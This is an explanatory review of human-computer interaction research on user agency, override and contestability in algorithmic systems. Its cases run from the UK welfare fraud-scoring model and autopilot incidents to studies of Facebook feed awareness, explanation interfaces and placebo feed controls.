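# User agency and contestability in algorithmic systems: what human-computer interaction research has found

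## What do user agency, override and contestability mean, and where did the research begin?

User agency is a person's ability to act on their own aims, both when they use a computer system and when a system is used to judge them. A system or process is contestable if people can challenge a decision and get it reviewed and changed. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, examine agency and contestability in algorithmic systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, recommends or generates things for people. Examples include film recommenders, autopilots and programs that help decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment. For a long time HCI researchers concentrated on the people operating a system, and only later turned to the people it is used to judge.

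### One flagged benefit claim

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's main welfare benefits, uses several models that score claims for the risk of fraud. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the process. The department feeds data from past claims into a machine-learning algorithm, which looks for patterns associated with fraud or error. The resulting model scores new claims, and the department pauses payment on those with high scores while a person reviews them. If the reviewer finds the claim correct, the department pays; if not, it investigates further. The outcome of the review goes back into the algorithm.

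The caseworker who does the review is the user. The claimant is the decision subject, meaning the person a decision is about, who may never use the system that makes it. Between them, they might respond to the flag in five ways.

| Action | What it involves | Caseworker (user) | Claimant (decision subject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Learn that a model scored the claim, and why the score came out as it did | Possible if the screen shows the score and its grounds | Possible only if the department explains |
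| Adjust | Change how the system behaves from now on, through settings or feedback | Indirectly, because review outcomes return to the algorithm | No |
| Override | Replace or change the output before it takes effect | Yes, by clearing the claim | No |
| Appeal | Ask someone with authority to look again at a decision | No, though a colleague may hear the appeal | Yes, where a route exists |
| Change circumstances | Alter the facts that the model scores, so as to do better next time | No | Sometimes, for someone who knows which facts count |

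Foxglove, a legal campaign group, spent three years getting the department to explain an algorithm that appeared to single out disabled claimants, and published the answers as *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. According to those answers, a caseworker reviews every case, and caseworkers receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. This differs from the Guardian's account, in which only high scores trigger a review, though the two accounts may describe different models. Hiding the score prevents caseworkers from relying on it, but also from disagreeing with it, so a caseworker who clears a claim undoes the model's effect without disputing its output.

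Whether a human decision counts as an override also depends on when it is made. "Real people always make the final call", a spokesperson said in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* That is true of the sequence the Guardian describes, but payment is paused before the final call. Stevens reports in *Risky business* that in January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents whose universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the department had suspended indefinitely. The longest suspension lasted 11 months, and officials offered little explanation beyond mentioning suspected fraud. A caseworker who clears a claim in the eleventh month isn't overriding the decision in the strict sense of changing an output before it takes effect, because for the claimant it took effect when the money stopped.

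Contestation is the act of challenging a decision. Osamor's constituents did this by taking their complaint to a politician, and people can also appeal, sue or protest in the street. Foxglove had meant to sue, but it first had to find out what the algorithm did. After three years, it still could not prove that the algorithm made any decision about a claim's status. If an institution can attribute every decision to a human, it is hard to identify an algorithmic decision to contest.

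Researchers study the last row of the table under the name algorithmic recourse, which means advice on what a person could change about themselves to get a better decision next time. The advice usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. For example, a rejected borrower might learn how much more income would have secured the loan. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* that recourse assumes the original decision was correct and leaves the work of fixing things to the person it went against. That may be fair for a loan applicant with a low income, but an honest claimant whom a fraud model has flagged by mistake has nothing to fix.

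### Control at the controls

HCI's interest in these questions began with highly trained users, such as airline pilots. A pilot may switch off the autopilot at any moment, and so has complete formal power to override it. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) used accident and incident reports to show that this power is of little use to a crew that doesn't know anything is wrong. Donald Norman was a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the paper appeared in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1990.

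In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause, and the plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, a three-engined aircraft was losing fuel from one wing while the autopilot kept it level. That crew found out only because the second officer mentioned an odd drop in one tank to the captain, who then noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. The plane was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

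The common explanation at the time was "overautomation": machines had pushed people out of the control loop, so people could no longer step in. Norman disagreed, and offered a thought experiment. Suppose the captain hands the plane to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's seat this is automation too, but a first officer who had to keep correcting more and more would probably say so. What went wrong in both flights, on this account, was that the autopilot gave the crew no feedback on how hard it was working. A third case had no automation in it at all. A commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated at the controls, and the first officer didn't realise, because this captain hardly ever answered anyway. (The case also sits a little awkwardly with the thought experiment, since here it was the human partner who stayed silent.)

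Norman recognized the objection that the information had been available the whole time. An autopilot steers by physically turning the same control wheel that the pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have looked at it. But while writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the incident report. A system therefore has to make its state noticeable to a busy person, not just visible somewhere. The standard method, an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, had already filled cockpits with alarms that crews found unreliable. Norman thought the answer was something like the running chatter of a good crew, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. Designers also had little reason to try, because automatic equipment works well without reporting what it is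 doing.

Norman later applied the argument to self-driving cars, but emphasized that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it grow complacent. Complacency is a harder problem than missing feedback. A better display might have helped the 747's crew, but it is less clear how one would help a driver who stopped paying attention many hours earlier.

Norman assumed that the machine would do much of the work. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab publicly debated whether ordinary users should hand their work over at all. The debate ran over two conferences, and excerpts appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

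Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the result immediately, ideally within a tenth of a second. One example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart and let the user narrow them down with sliders. Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He argued that people are willing to take responsibility for what they do with a display when they understand it and can predict what it will do. In his view, calling software "intelligent" or "autonomous" lets programmers and operators avoid responsibility by making the computer sound responsible instead.

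Maes defended software agents, which are programs that learn a person's habits, run continuously in the background and act without being asked. One of them, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, starting at $12, going no lower than $9 and holding out on price until near the end. Maes argued that direct manipulation suited an older world, in which a computer held only what its trained owner had put there. The web, she said, changed constantly and couldn't be mapped, and its new users had little training. She added that busy people have always delegated, and that people don't want to do some tasks even with perfect tools. She herself wouldn't fix her car's engine, for example, even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

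By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement a good interface and don't replace it, and that users must be able to understand an agent and to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": adaptive algorithms could run underneath, as they do in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to subject matter. Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-ordered data, while Maes worked with casual users and tasks where mistakes matter little. Her explanation seems right but incomplete. Neither of them had run an experiment comparing the two approaches, and Shneiderman closed by pleading with the audience to do studies.

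Two things in the exchange look more important now than they probably did then. First, both speakers moved between feeling in control and having control. Shneiderman said that a good overview gives users "the feeling of being in control" and that they can therefore be responsible for their decisions. Maes wanted an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control". People can have one without the other, and much later research examines how far the two differ. Second, one of Shneiderman's examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland's juvenile justice system, plotted by age and by how many days each had waited for a decision on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart made it obvious that many had waited longer. It gave officials an excellent view of these cases, but neither speaker asked what the young people themselves could see or do.

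*Intelligibility and Accountability* (Bellotti and Edwards, 2001) considers, at least partly, the people who use a system. Bellotti and Edwards, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote about context-aware systems, which sense where people are and what they seem to be doing, then act on it by, for instance, rerouting a phone call or sharing notes among the people in a meeting. They thought that no sensor could pick up the things that matter most here, such as whether a manager trusts an assistant and with what. Since these systems will sometimes guess wrong, they have to be able to show their users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about ...", which is how Bellotti and Edwards define intelligibility.

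Their model of it is the thermostat. A thermostat can't detect that a room is too hot for someone just back from a run, but it shows its target temperature and lets anyone change it. If the room stays hot while the setting looks reasonable, the occupant can infer that something has broken. Bellotti and Edwards worried about a trend in software engineering toward separating an application from the components that do its sensing and inference. An application built that way has no access to the reasons for its actions, so it can't show them to a user.

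They also had a rule for how much control to offer, which still reads well:

- Where there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system can act, provided the user can easily correct it.
- Where the doubt is significant, the system should ask for confirmation first.
- Where there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices.

Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect applied the first rule everywhere, and badly. It usually guessed right, but people found it infuriating because they could hardly stop it or undo its changes.

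Bellotti and Edwards used "accountability" mainly to mean that users should be answerable to each other when a system carries their actions to other people, a narrower sense than the word now suggests. One of the two had learned why this matters from PEPYS, an experimental system at a Xerox laboratory in Europe that logged what staff were doing. She found it had been tracking and recording her movements before she volunteered to use it. In the terms of the benefit example, she was its decision subject, or at least its data subject, before she was its user. The essay rests on cases like this one and on the authors' experience with prototypes, not on trials, so its recommendations are best read as design arguments.

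### Contestability as a design goal

Intelligibility lets a person see what a system is doing, but not necessarily challenge it. Tad Hirsch and colleagues made contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a machine's predictions, the aim in *Designing Contestability* (2017), which describes the design of a tool that assesses psychotherapists. Models will always make some mistakes, and in a field like mental health these can have serious consequences, so a professional should be able to explore a prediction, dispute it and feed the correction back before the prediction has any effect.

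The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *It's hard to argue with a computer* summarises a 2018 follow-up study of the same name, in which 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors each recorded a mock session of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling built on open questions and reflective listening. Software called CORE-MI sorted what they said into speech that fits the method, such as reflections, and speech that doesn't, such as unsolicited advice or confrontation. It then calculated scores, including the ratio between the two. Counsellors who see only the ratio can accept it or resent it, but if they can see that the software mistook a particular reflection for advice, they have something specific to object to.

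CORE-MI is unusual because the counsellor who reads the score is also the person it rates, so the user and the decision subject are the same. Most early arguments for contestability concerned professionals, who at least use the system themselves. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), for example, argued in *Shaping Our Tools* that contestability in software that supports expert decisions has clear advantages over transparency and explainability, the remedies policy-makers usually propose. They wanted experts to be able to engage with a system while using it, and they wanted governance that keeps its workings open to criticism afterwards.

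*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes its subject from designing for contestability, which, as Hirsch and colleagues did it, gives expert users a system they can probe and correct. Designing for contestation gives the people affected by a decision the means to appeal, and may involve no interaction with the algorithm at all. The paper's example is a group of twelve teachers in Houston, Texas. Their school district had used a statistical measure of pupils' progress to evaluate teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the measure kept its source code and method as trade secrets. The teachers needed enough information to challenge the dismissals, which a better dashboard for the district's managers would not have given them. They and their union argued successfully in court that the lack of this information breached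 their constitutional right to due process.

Later writers mostly use "contestability" for both things. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) describes contestable AI as systems "open and responsive to human dispute and intervention throughout their lifecycle", which covers both the counsellor and the teacher. This wider usage is convenient, but it makes it easy to present evidence about one as evidence about the other.

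### Rights, recourse and institutions

Much of this work appears at three conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery: CHI, the main HCI conference; CSCW, on computer-supported cooperative work, which covers groups and organisations; and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, which brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. Legal scholars and design researchers publish on the same questions elsewhere. Researchers across these fields use similar terms but often have different goals.

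Legal scholars start from rights. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) traces the right to contest an algorithm's decision to much older rights to challenge courts, officials and politicians, and argues that the operator should have to prove a decision was fair, rather than the individual having to prove it was unfair. Machine-learning researchers took up recourse, partly in response to interpretations of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that entitle people to an explanation they can act on. They treat recourse as a mathematical problem of finding a change that is feasible, easy for the person to make and still effective after the model is next updated. Karusala and colleagues observe that very few of these researchers have checked whether people can use such advice in practice.

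HCI researchers tend to study a system's surroundings and how people interact with both the system and the office behind it. Karusala and colleagues studied contestation where no algorithm was involved, among people seeking land deeds in rural India and affordable housing in and around Boston. People needed clear information about a decision to challenge it, but information alone was not enough. Challenges were possible largely because of the patient work of go-betweens such as charity workers and lawyers. Extending this finding from these bureaucracies to automated ones is an assumption, though a plausible one.

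When someone's benefit stops, a lawyer would ask whether the claimant had notice and a hearing, a recourse researcher would ask which inputs would have produced a lower score, and an HCI researcher would ask who would answer the claimant's call. Researchers also disagree about which parts of a system's supply chain people should be able to challenge. Balayn and colleagues complain that most research considers only a system's design or outputs, and leaves out issues such as data labellers' working conditions and the siting of data centres, which activists in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands have fought. Including these issues brings in many more people with grievances, but makes it harder to say who must answer them, because different organisations may be responsible for the data, the model and the decision to deploy it.

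## Do people understand the algorithms they use, and do explanations help?

People can't adjust, override or appeal what an algorithm does unless they know it exists. When HCI researchers first asked Facebook users about this, most users didn't know that the site used one.

### What the news feed left out

The News Feed, the stream of posts on Facebook's home page, had about 864 million daily users in September 2014. An algorithm that weighed close to 100,000 factors chose which of their friends' posts users saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, studied how many users knew this. They recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas that roughly matched the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. To avoid giving the answer away, they asked each person to imagine a friend called Sarah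 sharing a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) were sure it would. When these people missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or hadn't logged in often enough.

The researchers then used their program, FeedVis, to show participants which posts Facebook had left out of their feeds. It collected up to a week of posts and displayed them in two columns, with everything the participant's friends had posted on the left and only the posts Facebook had shown on the right. Posts in both columns had a blue background, and the missing ones were white. Another screen sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" (10% or less) to "mostly shown" (90% or more).

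Many participants were surprised and some were angry. More troubling, eleven found that they had misjudged friends whose posts never reached them. Seven had thought these friends didn't post, a few thought they had left Facebook, and others had decided that they weren't close enough for the friend to share things with them. One participant found a hidden post from a friend who was having a hard time, and said they would have offered support had they seen it. People who didn't know about the filter had attributed the missing posts to the causes they did know about, which were their own habits and their friends' feelings. The friends were in a position a little like the benefit claimant's, since an algorithm was judging their posts and they couldn't see the result.

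The anger mostly faded as people looked through the hidden posts, many of which were likes, comments and birthday wishes between friends that didn't concern them. By the end, 21 of the 40 appreciated the filtering. Participants objected much more to how Facebook ranked their friends than to which posts it chose. When asked to correct its choices, they moved on average 17% of a sample of twenty posts between "shown" and "hidden", but moved 43% of their friends into a different category.

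The 15 participants who already knew about the filtering had mostly worked it out for themselves, either by noticing that some friends appeared far more often than others or by reasoning that hundreds of friends must post too much to show. All 15 had used Facebook's settings to adjust their feed, while the six people who had never used those settings were all unaware. Years on Facebook and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn an algorithm exists by actively engaging with it, and that seeing its output isn't enough. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who suspects a filter has more reason to look for settings. *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, a larger survey of 990 American adults, doesn't settle which comes first. It found that awareness of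 algorithmic selection predicted passive engagement directly, but active engagement only through passive engagement.

Two to six months later the researchers emailed their participants, and 30 replied. Of these, 21 said they had started to manipulate what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to put the most recent posts first. Ten had changed how they treated their friends' posts. Some gave fewer likes because they now thought each like had consequences, and others gave more so that a particular friend would keep appearing. Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 people and lower for six. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. Another participant felt less snubbed when a post got little or no response, because they now knew that not everyone had seen it.

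Eslami and colleagues report that awareness of the feed's algorithm "bolstered overall feelings of control". They had no control group and relied on what participants told them. They did not test whether participants actually gained control, for example by checking whether liking more of a relative's posts kept that person in the feed.

### Folk theories, and when a wrong one works

A folk theory is a user's informal belief about how a system works. People form them even about the thermostat, which Bellotti and Edwards had held up as a model of an intelligible device. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* recounts a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of Michigan State University. Some people thought the thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is roughly correct. Others thought it was a valve, so that turning it further lets more heat through.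 The valve theory is wrong, and turning the dial to maximum won't warm a cold house any faster. Yet in some cases the people who believed it got more out of their thermostats, including lower energy use. A likely reason is that the theory correctly implies that turning the dial down when heat isn't needed saves fuel.

People can therefore act usefully on a theory that is wrong about why an algorithm behaves as it does, as long as it correctly predicts which way their actions will push the system.

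People's theories about Facebook vary a lot by this test. Participants in the 2015 study talked through their guesses while exploring FeedVis, and a follow-up paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), sorts the guesses of 40 Facebook users into ten folk theories. Under the "personal engagement" theory, the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. Under the "format" theory, plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo attached. Some participants thought the selection was random. Others held the "Eye of Providence" theory, in which Facebook sees everything and nobody can know how.

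The researchers then asked participants how they would change their own feeds. According to Quartz, people drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the "control panel" theory, in which your settings and the posts you have hidden determine what you see. Those two probably describe an algorithm with 100,000 factors no more accurately than the rest, but they suggest actions a user can take. Someone who believes Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable has no obvious next step. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feed. One woman, asked how she would get a story by her cousin to appear, said of the company, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

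Folk theories do the most damage when they lead users to blame a person for something the system did. Eslami and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some users blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures appeared so often because other users liked them. Blocking removed a friend from the feed but did not change the ranking that had caused the annoyance.

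More recent theories focus more on the companies' motives. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven workshops in 2024 with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. All of them already knew that an algorithm chose their feed. They thought it ignored the emotional weight of what it showed, so a distressing video could appear as soon as they opened the app and set their mood for the day. They also thought their feed could reveal what they had been watching to anyone who saw their screen, and some worried about being judged for the mental health content there. They believed the companies knowingly sacrificed users' well-being to keep them scrolling.

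This last theory affected what people did. When a platform showed a message telling them to take a break, one participant found it "very patronizing", but similar messages from video creators seemed helpful. The change from 2016 may have arisen partly because the organisers asked specifically about effects on well-being. They also kept paraphrased notes rather than recordings, and could not check any theory against the platforms' real systems.

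The participants couldn't check their theories either. One had blocked an account "like seven times" and still saw the content, and some people decided that the algorithm must be testing them. Milton and colleagues use "dangling" for using a feature and perceiving no change, and "guessing" for having several buttons that might do the job and no sign of which one will. Both terms extend Donald Norman's model of action, in which a person acts, looks at the result and tries again. Like the autopilot that Norman criticised, these feeds give too little feedback. Someone with a mistaken theory about a thermostat can eventually correct it by noticing whether the room gets warmer or colder. Someone whose feed looks the same after seven blocks learns very little, because the button may be slow, broken or a placebo control, meaning a setting that appears to work but doesn't do what it says.

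### Showing people the reasons and letting them edit

If people form poor theories of an algorithm because they can't see how it works, the obvious remedy is to show them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which the system shows users the reasons for each prediction and lets them correct those reasons as well as the prediction.

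Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program with one folder for hockey and one for baseball. A simple statistical model, known as naive Bayes, sorted the messages. For each folder it calculates a score:

score(hockey) = P(hockey) × P(word₁ | hockey) × P(word₂ | hockey) × …

P(hockey) is the share of labelled messages that are about hockey. P(word | hockey) is the number of times a word occurs in the hockey messages divided by the total number of words in them. To score a folder, the model multiplies these probabilities together, using every word in the new message that also occurs in its training messages. The message goes to the folder with the higher score. The model adds a small number, usually 1, to every word's count, because otherwise a word that has never occurred in a folder would make that folder's score zero.

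Kulesza and colleagues let users adjust that small number. Suppose that "Stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. The adjusted counts are 4 and 1, so if the folders are about the same size, each mention multiplies the odds of hockey by about four. A user who knows that the word is a strong sign of hockey can drag its bar upward on a chart, which might raise the number added to the hockey count from 1 to 5 and the ratio to 8 to 1. The researchers also rescaled the added number as more labelled messages came in, because otherwise the real counts would have gradually outweighed the user's correction.

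The screen also showed a cloud of the words behind each prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence, and a bar chart of the folder sizes. An undo button let users reverse any number of edits to the words. The researchers wanted explanations to be true to the model and complete without overwhelming users, but these aims conflict. They reduced the conflict partly by simplifying the model, which started with only ten words after tests showed that it did no better with fifty.

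In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program's sorting as accurate as possible. The model started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were unlabelled. Forty people had the full version. The other 37 had a version without explanations, in which they could only teach the model by putting messages in the right folder. Afterwards everyone took a paper test on a small made-up example, and a researcher who didn't know which group they were in graded their reasons for what the model would do. The table gives group averages. Accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the model found.

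| | Labelling only | Explanations and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, total out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Obvious words, out of 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words, out of 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes, out of 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy, model using a short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy, model using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

About three quarters of the 52% gain in understanding comes from subtle words, which have no obvious connection to a sport but happened to occur in the messages the model learned from. People can guess without an explanation that "hockey" counts toward hockey. The explanation group could also use a chart of important words during the test, so the score partly measures how well they could read an explanation, not only what they had learned. The bar chart of folder sizes taught people very little. Most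 participants in both groups failed every question about it, even though it was part of the explanation for every prediction.

Each action by the explanation group improved the model about twice as much as an action by the other group, and the explanation group rated their version as more helpful without finding it more work. But the other group, who could only label messages, labelled nearly four times as many. When the researchers later retrained everyone's model using all the words, the labelling group's models performed better. The editing tools seem to have discouraged labelling, since three people in the explanation group labelled nothing.

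### When reasons unsettle people

EluciDebug's users liked seeing the reasons, but Springer and Whittaker (2018) found a less uniform reaction in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*. They built a web page called the E-meter, on which people wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a gauge showed how positive or negative the software rated the text. The software added up weights for 600 words and ignored context. Its ratings differed from people's own ratings of their mood by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One version showed only the gauge, and the other also coloured each word according to its weight.

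Colouring the words improved understanding. People who saw only the gauge wondered whether it was picking up their tone of voice or measuring how fast they typed, while those who saw the coloured words generally realised that the system rated their text word by word. One student who had written about a best friend getting arrested saw that "best friend" had raised the rating.

Better understanding didn't always bring more confidence, though. In an experiment with 41 online workers, Springer and Whittaker measured the gap between how positive people thought their writing was and how positive they thought the gauge had rated it. With the gauge alone, the wider this gap, the less accurate people thought the system was (a correlation of −0.90). With coloured words, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Their regression implies that the coloured words lowered accuracy ratings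 when the gap was under about 1.3 points and raised them when it was larger. With no gap, the average rating was about 7.0 without coloured words and 5.6 with them. With a three-point gap, the ratings were about 1.8 and 3.5. People who thought the system was wrong found the coloured words reassuring because they could see that its approach was at least somewhat sensible. People who thought it was right began to notice its mistakes, such as colouring "thrilled" positive in the phrase "I was not thrilled".

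Springer and Whittaker mostly treat the loss of confidence as a drawback, but it could equally count as a success. Both versions used the same mediocre model, so anyone who had rated it very accurate because the needle happened to land in the right place was mistaken. The coloured words gave these people a more accurate view of the system, and did the same for people who had dismissed it. Springer and Whittaker did not test whether this helped people do anything better, such as predict when the gauge would fail.

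Springer and Whittaker's companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), has more evidence that people like systems better when they misunderstand them. Its 74 participants used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 over which one they would rather use again. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge wrongly said it took all of their writing into account. Others found the colours distracting, although a standard questionnaire on mental workload showed no difference between the versions. Some participants objected to things the model had got right. Several were puzzled that it gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, but earlier research links heavy use of "I" to low mood.

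Their proposed remedy is progressive disclosure, an old idea in interface design that originally meant hiding advanced controls until the user asks for them. Applied to explanations, it would start with the rating and a button for asking how the software calculated it. The first press would show one plain sentence, the second would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would show the remaining words and eventually the data and the model. The idea came from one of twelve student interviews, apparently the same ones their other paper draws on. In that interview, a participant who had already seen the coloured words tried to press the button again and was disappointed that nothing more came up.

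Springer and Whittaker didn't test the design, which gives explanations only to people who ask. People with a false but comfortable theory of how a system works have no reason to ask. The 25 Facebook users who thought they were seeing everything wouldn't have pressed a button labelled "How did we choose these posts?", at least not until something looked wrong. Springer and Whittaker partly acknowledge this problem, saying that designers should expose false assumptions and that a doctor using diagnostic software may need an explanation that provokes doubt. The right amount to show therefore depends on whether the designer wants people to accept a system or scrutinise it, and user studies that measure satisfaction or trust will tend to favour designs that encourage acceptance.

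Both teams also had an advantage that designers of newer systems lack, because they chose models simple enough for a screen to show nearly everything the model used. The usual way to explain a neural network is to explain a simpler model that approximates it, so the explanation is partly wrong. Chatbot users can also misread those systems because much of what shapes an answer never appears on the screen.

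### From understanding more to doing more

The best direct evidence on whether people who understand a system better can do more with it comes from Kulesza and colleagues, who found that participants with higher scores on the understanding test tended to end up with more accurate models. The correlation was modest, at 0.28, which means that rank on one measure accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in rank on the other. It was also calculated across both groups. The people who saw explanations had higher understanding scores, but they also had the word-editing tools, so the two measures could have risen together even if understanding contributed nothing. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed a group that could see the reasons but not change them and another that could change the words without seeing the reasons, and it included neither.

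Kulesza and colleagues expected that explanations without any means of correction would frustrate people, who would see what was wrong but have no clear way to fix it. The E-meter was close to such a system, and half its users ended up preferring the version that told them less. The Facebook users who could think of no way to make a cousin's post appear had many theories about how the feed worked, and the workshop participants had quite elaborate ones. In the EluciDebug experiment, the labelling group understood their model less well but produced the most accurate one, by doing a lot of simple, reliable work. Understanding seems to be most useful when labels are scarce or when someone wants a particular result quickly. A benefit claimant who learns the reasons for a risk score has nothing to edit, but might still use those reasons as grounds for an appeal.

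People who understand a system but can't change it often change their own behavior instead. Seventeen of the 41 E-meter users said they had altered their writing to influence the reading, though the page had asked them to describe how they felt. One of the Facebook users who already knew about the filter sometimes ignored friends' posts to manipulate the system, and others in the follow-up held back likes they would otherwise have given. Holding back likes gives users some agency over their feeds, but it also lets the algorithm influence how they treat their friends.

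## Do settings and feedback buttons give users control?

People can steer a feed indirectly by holding back likes, or directly by using the switches, sliders and buttons that platforms offer, such as YouTube's "Not interested". Most researchers who study these direct controls have measured either whether they change what people see or whether they make people feel in control, but not both.

### A slider that only shuffled the feed

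To study the feeling of control, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity. For some participants, the slider put the posts in random order instead. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. With both working and random controls, they often blamed themselves when the posts didn't match what they had asked for, much as Facebook users had blamed their own scrolling for posts they missed.

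If that holds generally, asking people how much they like a control reveals almost nothing about whether it works. Companies could also easily please users without letting them change anything. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, note that placebo controls already exist, such as pedestrian-crossing buttons and the "close door" buttons in lifts. In a more serious case, Facebook offered a setting that was supposed to limit data sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

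Hsu and colleagues, with Vaccaro as a co-author, wanted to know why the random slider had pleased people. They tested four possible mechanisms:

- Expectations: people expect a popularity slider to improve the feed, so after using it they feel that they have improved it. Only people who use the slider should benefit.
- Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfying results, so pressing almost any button should please them without making them feel more in control.
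- Sovereignty: people value having a control available, so they should benefit even if they never touch it.
- Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied and surprising than one in time order. In that case the random slider really did improve the feed, and the original finding wasn't purely a placebo effect.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of a feed. They put more people in the versions with a user control because they expected many to ignore it.

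| Version | Order of posts at the start | Participants | Used the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Newest first | 66 | – |
| No control | Random | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | Newest first | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Placebo popularity slider | Newest first | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| "Swap first two threads" button | Newest first | 150 | 43 (29%) |

The 762 participants came from a panel that represents US households. Each chose up to six topics, such as sport or cute photos, and browsed for 60 seconds. Each of the working slider's seven positions showed threads (chains of tweets that reply to one another) within one range of popularity, measured by likes. The placebo slider shuffled all the threads, divided them into seven equal groups and showed one group at each position. Both sliders started switched off, so people who ignored them saw the same feed as people who had no control.

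Satisfaction hardly differed between the versions. The largest gap, between the working slider and the randomly ordered feed with no control, was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, with a 96% probability, under the statistical model, that it was below 0.45 points. The placebo slider's advantage over no control was smaller still, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues had found a gain of about one point from a placebo slider.

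One reason is that fewer than a third of the people with a control used it. Those who moved either slider felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. Neither random order, the swap button nor an unused slider raised satisfaction. That leaves expectations as the remaining explanation, but the support for it is fairly thin. Hsu and colleagues didn't measure expectations, because asking about them can change them. They also couldn't randomly assign people to use the slider, so those who chose to use it may already have been easier to please.

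Research in psychology offers some support for this mechanism. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to win, although the researchers had been confident that it would. Where it seemed to, some participants already believed that the options differed. Likewise, a slider may reassure mainly people who already think that sliders work.

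Hsu and colleagues then repeated the test with 123 Twitter users browsing their own feeds. This time at least 60% of those with a slider used it, but average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no control. People who left their slider alone reported feeling more in control but weren't any more satisfied. The researchers suggest that by "in control" these people may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider may have meant that they had changed it, and only this second sense of control seems to go with satisfaction.

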